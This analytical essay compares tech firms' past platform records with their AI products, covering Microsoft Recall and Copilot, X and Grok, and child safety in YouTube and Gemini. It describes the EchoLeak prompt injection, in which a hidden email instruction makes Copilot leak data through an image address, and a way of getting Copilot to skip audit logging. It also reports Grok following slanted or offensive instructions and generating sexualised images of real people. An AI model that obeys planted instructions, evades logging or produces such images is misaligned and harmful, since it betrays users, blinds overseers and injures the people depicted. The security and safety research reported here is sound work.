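Microsoft let volunteer testers try the new version in November 2024 and released it generally on 25 April 2025, about ten months late. It was received less warmly than its engineering deserved. Reviewers at Tom's Hardware had found in December 2024 that the filter still let Recall save some card numbers, such as one typed into Notepad. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began using a setting meant for copy-protected films to stop Recall from capturing its windows, and complained that Microsoft had given developers no better way. The browser Brave also began blocking Recall in July. Windows Central reported in January 2026 that people inside Microsoft regarded Recall in its current form as a failure and were considering how to rework it.

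That April, Hagenah released a second tool. He accepted that the sealed storage was sound, but his program waited for the user to unlock Recall and then collected the data as Windows passed it to the screen. Microsoft replied that this did not cross any security boundary, because a program running as the user can generally see what the user sees. Both were right on the facts but disagreed about whether a complete history of someone's screen needs more protection than the screen itself.

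### Faults in Copilot and the prediction about outsiders

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for offices, searches an employee's email and documents to answer questions. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs described an attack on it called EchoLeak. The attacker sent the employee an email with instructions hidden in ordinary prose. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put private information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then sent that information to the attacker by fetching the image. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim Labs had told Microsoft about the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it before the attack was made public and said that no customer had been affected.

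Two other cases reflect less well on Microsoft. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security firm Pistachio, revealed that users could get Copilot to summarise a file without the access appearing in the company's audit log, simply by asking it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed this but chose not to notify customers, whose logs might have been incomplete for months. Early in 2026 the company admitted that for some weeks Copilot had summarised emails that users had marked confidential, despite settings that should have prevented it. Microsoft said that nobody had seen anything they were not already entitled to see.

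The prediction was that Microsoft would fix such faults only after outsiders exposed them. Recall fits it well, and Copilot's missing log entries also fit. EchoLeak fits only in part, because an outsider found the fault but Microsoft repaired it before it became public. The prediction is almost impossible to confirm, because faults that Microsoft's staff find and fix themselves seldom make news. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems, reported in January 2025 that it had tested more than a hundred generative AI products.

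Outsiders also routinely report possible vulnerabilities to Microsoft. By the company's count, researchers and partners reported more than 70,000 over the twenty years to 2022, and it had paid more than $40 million in rewards since 2011.

Recall is more informative than the Copilot cases because the fault had little to do with AI. Microsoft stored sensitive data carelessly, switched the feature on by default and planned to sell it within a month. Windows had drawn the same complaints before, and they recurred in the same division weeks after a federal board had told the company to put security first. Of all the pairs examined so far, this is the one where the old record is most clearly connected to the new product. In 2023 it would have been reasonable to expect a basic security flaw in an AI feature for Windows, but not to expect Microsoft to hold the feature back for ten months to repair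 it.

### Models of its own

In August 2025 Microsoft began public tests of MAI-1-preview, the first foundation model its AI division had trained in-house, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Launches Public Testing of First In-House Foundation Model* reported. At its 2026 developer conference it added MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, said the company had trained it on "clean and commercially licensed data", according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* (2026). MAI Cyber 2 Flash, one of the models Microsoft AI released in November, is meant for security work on large bodies of code, and Microsoft could clearly use it itself, given its history of security failures.

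Microsoft has also rebuilt its internal rules and strengthened its reviews before release, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). According to a companion page, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the rules now have separate chapters for those who develop a model and those who deploy it. Responsibility for Sydney was split between these roles, since OpenAI developed the model and Microsoft deployed it. The rules also follow the Security Development Lifecycle more closely than before, so a procedure that grew out of Gates's memo now shapes how Microsoft reviews its AI.

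Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and leaves other risks to the ordinary rules. Those rules would apply to a chatbot that declares its love to a journalist, as Sydney did, so they are the ones relevant to preventing a similar incident.

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It forbids models to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also sets out a chain of command for deciding whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict.

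The draft came in a month when Anthropic and OpenAI were already discussing a slowdown, so Microsoft was not especially early. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that companies should tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are, but he would not say whether Microsoft would join the safety pact that other laboratories were preparing. He listed several obstacles to placing outside evaluators inside a company, starting with the need to find a neutral one. His earlier essay on "humanist superintelligence", the idea behind the code, had divided readers on the forum LessWrong. The person who shared it there, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, expected accusations of safety washing but thought it was an honest attempt.

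Microsoft asked the public to comment on the draft code, whereas it had released its chatbots in 2016 and 2023 before collecting comments. However, the code covers only MAI models, according to the title of the consultation, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Copilot also runs on models from OpenAI and, since September 2025, Anthropic, so its users may be talking to a model that the code does not cover. No model trained under the finished code exists yet.

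## X: from Twitter's moderation cuts to Grok

Microsoft added reviewers and written procedures between Tay and Bing Chat, but Elon Musk cut most of Twitter's staff, including many who worked on safety, in the year before Grok. From those cuts and the company's conduct that year, one could have predicted that Grok would have few safety staff and few safeguards, and that the company would blame users and critics for any harm.

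### Who was left at Twitter

Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the company had shrunk from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has better figures for the safety staff. The company gave them after eSafety ordered it in June 2023 to answer questions about hate speech.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
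|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Content moderators on the payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Critics of the cuts can cite the first row, and defenders the fourth. The number of people moderating posts, including contractors, fell by only about 13%. In November 2022 Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, similarly said the first round of layoffs had cut about 15% of his department, compared with half of the whole company. The 80% cut in safety engineers roughly matched the reduction in staff across the company, so Musk does not seem to have singled out safety, and he mostly spared the contractors who read reports.

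For predicting Grok's conduct, though, the cuts to engineers matter more than the cuts to contractors. A platform can make up for poor moderation software by having thousands of people review posts, but a chatbot replies too quickly for anyone to check its answers first, so its users depend on the people who build the filters and test the model.

Twitter also gave up outside advice. The day after the sale, Musk said that a council with "widely diverse viewpoints" would meet before the company restored any banned accounts. Instead the company began restoring them in November and disbanded its Trust and Safety Council in December without replacing it. X told the regulator that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, apparently counting only Australian ones; press reports put the worldwide figure at about 62,000. Twitter had suspended 194 of the 6,103 for hateful conduct. X said it had assessed the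 risk of every account it restored, but it gave none extra scrutiny afterwards. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, called the combination of fewer safety staff and returning offenders "a bit of a perfect storm" in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

Ella Irwin, who had taken over trust and safety, defended the company's moderation in December 2022, telling Reuters that Twitter was relying more on automation, had dropped some manual reviews and had freed her team to move fast. The Australian figures show that responses to reports of hate speech became slower. The median response time rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. But Irwin had mainly been describing automatic removals, particularly of child exploitation material, which these medians do not cover.

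The regulator's figures also show that Twitter rejected more than 99% of the hateful conduct reports it handled both before and after the sale, which is in X's favor. It found a breach of its rules in 0.86% of them before and 0.75% afterwards.

### Hate speech and fake accounts

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of whether the site got worse. The researchers collected English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, a period covering all of Musk's time as chief executive. Five times a day, at random moments, they downloaded five minutes' worth of posts containing a word from a list of slurs. They then used Google software that scores how toxic a text is to remove posts that were probably harmless or mainly pornographic. They read 100 posts from before this filtering and 100 from after it, and judged 44 of the first group and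 91 of the second clearly harmful. To account for changes in overall activity on the site, they also collected posts containing one of three ordinary words, "thing", "any" or "tell", as a baseline.

Hateful posts rose about 50%, from an estimated 2,179 a week before the sale to 3,246 after it, while the baseline rose 8%. The largest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of a beer brand that had worked with a transgender influencer. Without that week, the overall increase was 44%. Posts containing a slur against transgender people more than tripled. The weekly numbers are small for a site of Twitter's size because the word list and filter were strict, and the whole hate sample came to about 3,000 posts.

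An earlier study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), had found a larger jump, of roughly 100%, just after the sale. Hickey and colleagues attributed most of the difference to one common insult that they dropped from the list, and to a high level of hate speech in the weeks just before Musk took over. That early rise came before the layoffs, which makes it harder to blame the layoffs for the increase. Some users may have been anticipating looser rules, but the researchers had no inside information from the company and made no claim about causes.

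Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70%. The comparison with ordinary posts is less certain here, because the paper gives their increase as 4% in its introduction and 24% in its results, and its printed totals work out to 32%. The increase for hateful posts was larger than any of these figures. Likes per hateful post rose by only 13%, so most of the extra likes came from an increase in the number of hateful posts.

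Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". To find fake accounts, the researchers looked for groups that used the same hashtags in the same order, reposted the same things or were active at the same times. With each method they identified roughly 4,000 of 3.1 million accounts, and the amount those accounts posted did not change significantly after the sale. The fake accounts had not gone away, but the evidence that they multiplied is weak. A random sample of accounts looked more bot-like after the sale, but a sample weighted towards active accounts showed no significant difference.

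X's main reply on hate speech is that it limits the reach of hateful posts instead of deleting them all. It told the Australian regulator that by July 2023 it had labelled more than 700,000 posts, that a labelled post reached 81% fewer people than a "healthy" one, and that only 4% of authors appealed. X introduced the labels in April 2023, so a study that ended in early June would barely have caught their effect. The study also had no view counts from before the sale, so it could not test the claim directly.

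The company's other standard defence is Community Notes, through which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. Twitter started it in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Musk opened it to readers worldwide in December 2022. A proposed note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, the software models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

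$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously this user tends to rate. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale that the software learns from past ratings, and which in practice looks a lot like the political left and right. Their product accounts for the approval that comes from shared politics. The approval left over is $i_n$, the note's own merit, which generally has to reach about 0.4 for the note to appear.

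Requiring opponents to agree on a note is a good way to stop one side from taking over the corrections, but agreement takes time. A note also only corrects a claim. If someone posts an altered picture of a woman, users can add a note explaining that it is fake, but the picture stays up.

Much of this evidence was not available to a forecaster in October 2023. The Australian numbers appeared in January 2024 and the longer study in 2025. The forecaster would have had Musk's total, Roth's 15%, the first study of hate speech and much press coverage. That was enough to predict that Musk's next company would have a small safety staff, but not to predict its size.

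### Two failures of Grok's instructions

Grok's first scandals came from its system prompt. In February 2025 users noticed an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and, according to The Decoder, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things, such as baseball. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted similar claims. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt early that morning. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent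 employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad replies around the clock.

If xAI's account was accurate, one person acting in the early morning could still change what Grok told everyone on X, three months after the company had blamed another person for much the same thing.

Grok's next failure had more than one possible cause. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over that holiday weekend xAI told the chatbot, in its published prompt, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". X suspended Grok's replies that evening.

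xAI's apology on 12 July gave a different explanation. Late on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to the software around the model had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. eWeek described some of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. When the post came from an extremist, the model supplied more extremism. Tay, too, had given people back what they fed it.

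The company deleted the old code, published the new prompt and said that the underlying language model was not at fault. On the same day, according to Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, the training was also at fault, and correcting the prompt could only hide the problem. The line about political incorrectness may also have contributed. xAI had removed it on 8 July, four days before it blamed the update.

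xAI does deserve some credit here. Outsiders could spot the weekend change because the company had kept its promise from May to publish the prompts. The promise to prevent surprises was harder to keep.

### Images of real people

xAI had at first told the people who label its training material to skip anything sexual, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. One person who worked on the image generator said it was now acceptable to label AI-made nudes. That person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and guessed that Grok went along with about 90% of them.

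In June 2025 a post on X pointing out such replies drew more than 27 million views. Two people told the reporters that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities, and that the staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's own filters were not much use either, because X usually found child abuse images by comparing each picture with a database of known ones, and a picture that Grok had just made would not be in it.

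That December xAI built its image editor into X for every user. Anyone could tag Grok under someone else's photograph, ask for a change and get the result as a public reply. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after (*Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*).

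### From 20,000 images to three million

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that X had sued in 2023. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool helped to sort them. By its count, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced, 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children. The group then assumed that the rest of the images were like the sample, so that each sampled image stood for about 231 others:

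$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}, \qquad \frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}300$$

Sampling error hardly affects the first figure, since another random sample of that size would nearly always give a total within about 1% of it. The second figure is much less exact because it depends on only 101 pictures, and a reasonable range is 19,000 to 28,000. Sorting mistakes could matter more than sampling error. If the tool wrongly flagged one image in a thousand as a sexualised child, it would add about 20 to the 101, unless somebody checked the results by hand.

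Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group counted images as "sexualised" if they showed sexual poses or sexual fluids, but also if they were realistic pictures of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The group did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real women from pictures of people who do not exist. The estimate of three million is therefore not the number of people whom Grok undressed without their consent, which nobody outside the company knows.

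Two other counts used different rules.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, before 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

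Conger and colleagues applied their share to the 4.4 million images and got 1.8 million, which they called conservative. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) also found that 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, though it did not report that all of these were sexualised. It used Google's Gemini to judge the ages, so this figure too depends on how well a model can tell a teenager from an adult. The three shares differ about as much as their definitions would lead one to expect. X had good reason to distrust a group it had taken to court, but a newspaper and a separate research group got results of the same order of magnitude.

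### A warning, a paywall and a block

The company first responded by warning users. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that, around the same time, the Grok account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The account mostly posts model-generated text, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI wrote this.

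By 6 January governments around the world were protesting, according to *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026). On the night of 8 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. This greatly reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, because subscribers have payment details on file. But subscribers could still digitally undress people, and Futurism noted that Grok's website still made such images for free. Critics said X had turned the abuse into a paid feature.

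Six days later X's Safety account announced a technical block to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for subscribers or anyone else. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI said it would apply similar limits in the separate Grok app wherever such pictures were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the app after that.

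X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X, and some pictures were still available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem was continuing.

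Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within about two days of the outcry in 2024. X narrowed its tool in stages over two weeks and never switched it off, although it could have, since it had silenced Grok's replies within a day the previous July. The reason for the difference may have been commercial. X's head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its busiest days ever, and according to Siddiqui and colleagues, daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December.

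### Two or three people

Siddiqui and colleagues also reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Two unnamed people gave them the figure, and neither Musk nor xAI answered their questions.

The three-person team's job was to prevent severe harms, such as somebody using Grok to build a cyberweapon. Other people at xAI were responsible for product safety and the model's behaviour, and X still had its own moderators, so the team's size understates how many people were working to prevent harm. xAI was not short of staff in general, since it employed hundreds of "AI tutors" to label Grok's output.

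The wider safety group was also small, and it was shrinking. In early December 2025, weeks before the surge in images, three senior staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to brief its leaders on safety (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). After the scandal, xAI advertised several new safety jobs.

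xAI's published instructions for Grok were permissive on safeguards. Virginia's attorney general, who sued the company in November 2026, pointed out that xAI had told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a child, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). These instructions make sense as a way to avoid needless refusals, because "girl" often means a grown woman, but they are a poor idea in a tool that edits strangers' photographs.

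The prediction of few staff and few safeguards therefore came true, though xAI was only partly "like Twitter". Musk cut a safety staff that Twitter had built up over many years, while xAI was a new company that never hired many safety staff. In both cases he ended up with far fewer safety engineers than his competitors thought they needed.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that users had also got Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, so the fault was not unique to Grok. But Grok made this easier and posted the result publicly, in a reply under the woman's own photograph.

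### "Bad actors"

The second prediction, that the company would blame users and critics, did not hold for the first failures. In February and May 2025 xAI blamed employees. In July it blamed its own code and apologised, although Musk had earlier said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the responsibility on users.

In January 2026 the blame shifted to people outside the company. Besides the warning to users, Musk said that Grok refused to produce anything illegal and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes lead to something unexpected, which the company would fix at once. He said he knew of no naked images of minors, and he accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship. xAI answered reporters' requests for comment with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

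xAI later took users to court. It sued a man in South Carolina that summer for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok, and Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, noted that the company was itself facing suits that argued the opposite. By November it had brought at least three such cases. Prosecuting people who make this material is reasonable in itself, and other companies report them to the police. It is less usual for a chatbot's maker to sue them.

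xAI, by then renamed again as SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave the fullest statement of its position that month, in response to the suits by Virginia and Oregon. In the statement, quoted at length in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the company said that people made the images by deliberately breaking the terms of service and "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and that software now screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards.

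Some of this is true. Users did trade tricks for getting around Grok's limits, and the company did tighten them in January. Whether it acted "promptly" depends on which event you count from. The technical block came 14 days after Musk's bikini picture, which is reasonably quick for a change to a product with hundreds of millions of users. But it came about seven months after the post with 27 million views, and warnings from X's own staff had no effect during that time.

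The claim about circumvention is harder to accept. If a worker who watched the requests come in was even roughly right that Grok complied with nine out of ten, most people did not need to circumvent anything. The company may mean something narrower, since its statement is about "explicit" images. Many of the three million images showed women in bikinis, which most platforms' rules do not count as explicit. On this reading, the company and its critics both describe January accurately, but the company's defence does not cover most of what people complained about.

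The prediction about blame was thus wrong for 2025 and largely right for 2026, possibly because there was no outsider to blame for a system prompt in 2025, whereas a user had requested each of the millions of images.

### Twitter's record or Musk's stated aim

Musk said what kind of chatbot he wanted before Grok existed. In December 2022 he complained about companies training AI to be "woke", and in April 2023 he announced plans for a "maximum truth-seeking" rival. When Grok launched that November, xAI advertised that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. Someone who knew only these statements, and nothing about the layoffs at Twitter, could have predicted that the chatbot would have fewer limits and would eventually say something appalling.

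The July failure fits the stated aim better than it fits Twitter's record. Musk's policy for the network was to let users post offensive things but show those posts to fewer people. With Grok, the company itself wrote the instruction to be offensive, which its treatment of users' posts had not quite foreshadowed.

The aim behind Grok does not explain the sloppiness. A company can want a chatbot that is rude about politics and still require two people to approve a change to its prompt. It can also refuse to edit photographs of strangers, since editing them has nothing to do with seeking the truth. In January, Musk said that American users with adult settings on could make pictures of topless adults as long as the adults were imaginary. Grok had already been going well beyond that limit for months with pictures of real people. The failure was in reviewing and testing, and Twitter's rushed sale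 of verification badges is the better precedent for it.

A third influence was the desire for growth. Grok trailed far behind ChatGPT, and in 2025 Musk repeatedly pressed his staff to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues. Virginia's complaint alleges that he pursued sexual content as a way to stand out and make money, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). He had used a similar measure at Twitter, where he said he wanted to maximise "unregretted user-minutes". Many firms track how long people stay, so this is modest evidence. But Musk seems to have carried this specific habit from the platform to the chatbot, and nobody has yet produced similar evidence for YouTube and Gemini.

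Musk bought Twitter because he thought it restricted speech too much. That belief led to the aim of a less restricted chatbot and, along with a need to save money, to the cuts to Twitter's safety staff. The record and the aim are therefore not rival causes. Anyone who knew his opinions in October 2023 already knew much of what they could learn from Twitter's record. The record also showed that he would act on those opinions quickly, with few people to check the work.

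Since January, xAI has been hiring safety staff, while Musk has not given up the aim of a less restricted chatbot. This offers a rough test of whether thin staffing or that aim was the main cause of Grok's failures. If it was thin staffing, the failures should become rarer even though the aim hasn't changed. IBTimes UK's June report is evidence against that, but a single report from five months into the hiring doesn't settle the question.

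## Protection of children on the platforms and in the chatbots

The pictures of children were the worst part of the Grok scandal, and all three companies have long records on child safety. The ninth prediction was that protections for children would come after launch.

The table compares the products on the same points, and adds ChatGPT because OpenAI had no earlier platform. A dash means there is no comparable evidence. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published the ratings for Gemini in *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) and for Grok in *Grok and @grok on X* (2026).

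| Product | Minimum age | Age check | Defaults for minors | Outside rating | First protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 13, or younger through a parent | Stated birth date; software estimates in the US since 2025 | Private uploads, break reminders | — | Optional filter in 2010, children's app in 2015 |
| Gemini | 13, or younger through a parent since 2025 | Same Google account | Extra filters, no romantic role-play | High risk, September 2025 | November 2023, when teenagers got access |
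| Twitter/X | 13 | Stated birth date | Private account, messages only from approved people | — | Matching of known abuse images from 2013 |
| Grok | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | None on the website, stated age in the app | Plain chat, children's voice modes, one companion | Unacceptable, January 2026 | Kids Mode, by July 2025 |
| Xbox | None, with a parent's consent | Stated birth date | Limits on contact and spending | — | Parental controls at launch in 2001 |
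| Copilot | 13 in most countries | Stated birth date | No erotic chat at any age | — | — |
| ChatGPT | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | Stated age since 2023, estimates since 2026 | Stricter filters | Moderate risk in 2025 | Age question in April 2023 |

The minimum ages are weak evidence about the companies, because 13 is the age at which a legal requirement ends. An American law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13.

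### YouTube's youngest viewers

The YouTube Kids app launched in February 2015. It took its videos from the main site, and software did most of the filtering. In November 2017 the New York Times and the writer James Bridle described videos that had got past the filters, including cartoons in which Peppa Pig drank bleach and characters from PAW Patrol killed themselves. Some were parodies for adults. Others seemed to come from channels that made whatever the recommender might show a toddler and filled the titles with search terms.

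YouTube replied that over the previous 30 days it had removed as unsuitable fewer than 0.005% of the videos viewed in the app. That figure counts only videos YouTube had already found. By the end of the month the company had deleted more than 150,000 videos across the site and turned off comments on more than 625,000. The following April it let parents limit the app to channels people had picked by hand, which it could have offered in 2015.

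The 2019 settlement concerned children's data rather than content. YouTube described itself as a site for a general audience, which spared it the duties that COPPA places on services for children. It also assured an advertising company that it had no users under 13. But according to the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, its salespeople told the toy maker Mattel that YouTube was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11", and told another toy maker that it was the website children visited most. Without asking parents, YouTube collected identifiers that track a browser across the web and used them to sell targeted advertisements on children's channels.

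Google paid $170 million to settle the YouTube case, $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York State. The total was a record for a COPPA case and equaled about nine hours of Alphabet's revenue that year. The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement three to two. In *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019), the privacy group EPIC expected the business model to change little. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who dissented, wanted a "technological backstop" because the settlement relied on channel owners to label their own videos.

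From January 2020, YouTube treated all viewers of videos labelled as made for children as if they were children. It stopped personalised advertisements and turned off comments on those videos, and used software to look for videos without the right label. Critics had been too pessimistic about the business model, but Slaughter's concern about the labels had some merit. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over YouTube videos that it had not marked as made for children.

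On 25 March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a woman who used their services compulsively as a small child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jury decided that both companies knew the design of their services was dangerous for minors, or likely to be, and gave too little warning. Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

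Because of Section 230, the plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay rather than on what users had posted. YouTube argued that it is a streaming platform, not social media. The judge refused a new trial in June, and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Interaksyon's *Google's YouTube settles case over social media harm to children* reported that Google's share was $1.8 million and that there were more than 3,300 similar lawsuits in California's state courts alone.

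The woman was 20 when the case ended, so much of the conduct in dispute belongs to YouTube's platform record, but the verdict came too late to inform a forecast made in January 2023. A forecaster then would have known about the bleach videos and the data settlement, and would reasonably have expected Google to give children access to a chatbot before building filters.

### Gemini for teenagers and younger children

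That forecast would have got the order wrong. Bard accepted only adult accounts at launch (Android Authority, *Google opens up Bard access to teens around the world*, 2023). Google opened it to teenagers on 16 November 2023, 240 days after launch. In *How we’ve created a helpful and responsible Bard experience for teens*, Doshi (2023) wrote that the company had first consulted child-safety specialists and trained Bard to keep topics such as illegal drugs out of its answers to teenagers. Bard would also check its answer against the web the first time a teenager asked a factual question.

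These safeguards depended on teenagers having given Google their real age. The company did not announce until July 2025 that it would start checking the ages of a small set of American users, according to *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025).

In May 2025 Google extended Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link. According to The Record's *New Google program targeting children with AI chatbot*, Google told parents by email that their children could use Gemini for homework or stories, and that it would let them know once a child had done so. The campaign groups EPIC and Fairplay complained to the FTC in *Potential COPPA Violations in Google’s Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025) that telling parents was not the same as getting their verifiable consent first. EPIC's companion letter to Sundar Pichai,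 *Suspending Gemini Rollout Due to the AI Chatbot’s Unaddressed, Significant Risks* (2025), began with "Once again".

Google could answer that parents had already consented when they set up the accounts. It is a fair legal question whether that consent covers a new kind of data, a child's conversations with a chatbot. According to its help page, Google now requires a parent to switch Gemini on before a child under 13 can use it. Google does not offer Gemini to that age group in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. If the 2025 email described the original arrangement correctly, Google now asks for parents' permission beforehand instead of notifying them afterwards.

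Common Sense Media rated both versions for minors "high risk" that September. Its testers thought each was the adult product with filters added, and the same could be said of YouTube Kids in 2015. According to Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13*, Gemini refused to write a story about a monster chasing a girl or to tell a child where to get caffeine, but it gave child accounts specific instructions for obtaining LSD and other illegal drugs. It also lost track of what a child had said earlier in the same chat. This protected privacy, but it also meant a child could mention self-harm and soon afterward get information about dangerous household chemicals. The average answer was written for readers aged 15 or 16.

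Gemini's version for teenagers consistently told testers that it was a computer and refused romantic role-play even when they pushed, but it did badly in long conversations about mental health. In one exchange reproduced in Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025), a tester posing as a teenager wrote that other people could hear their thoughts. Gemini identified a possible delusion and urged professional help, but when the tester replied that nothing was wrong, it apologised for the confusion. This was a known weakness of chatbots in general, since Bing Chat had shown in 2023 that good behaviour in a short exchange is weak evidence of good behaviour in a long one.

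The ratings are limited because the testers looked for failures and did not report how often ordinary children would encounter them. Google said it had added safeguards after some responses did not work as intended, but it also suspected that the testers had used features closed to minors. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, published in March 2026, describes rules that stop Gemini from claiming to be sentient or simulating romance with young users. The company also said that its adversarial testers, who look for ways to make products misbehave before others find them, had run more than 350 exercises in 2025.

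The following month, 34 days after the Gavalas family sued, Google changed how Gemini handles a possible suicidal crisis. According to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), a link to a helpline now stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reported the change alongside the growing number of similar lawsuits.

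### Character.AI's lawsuits and Google

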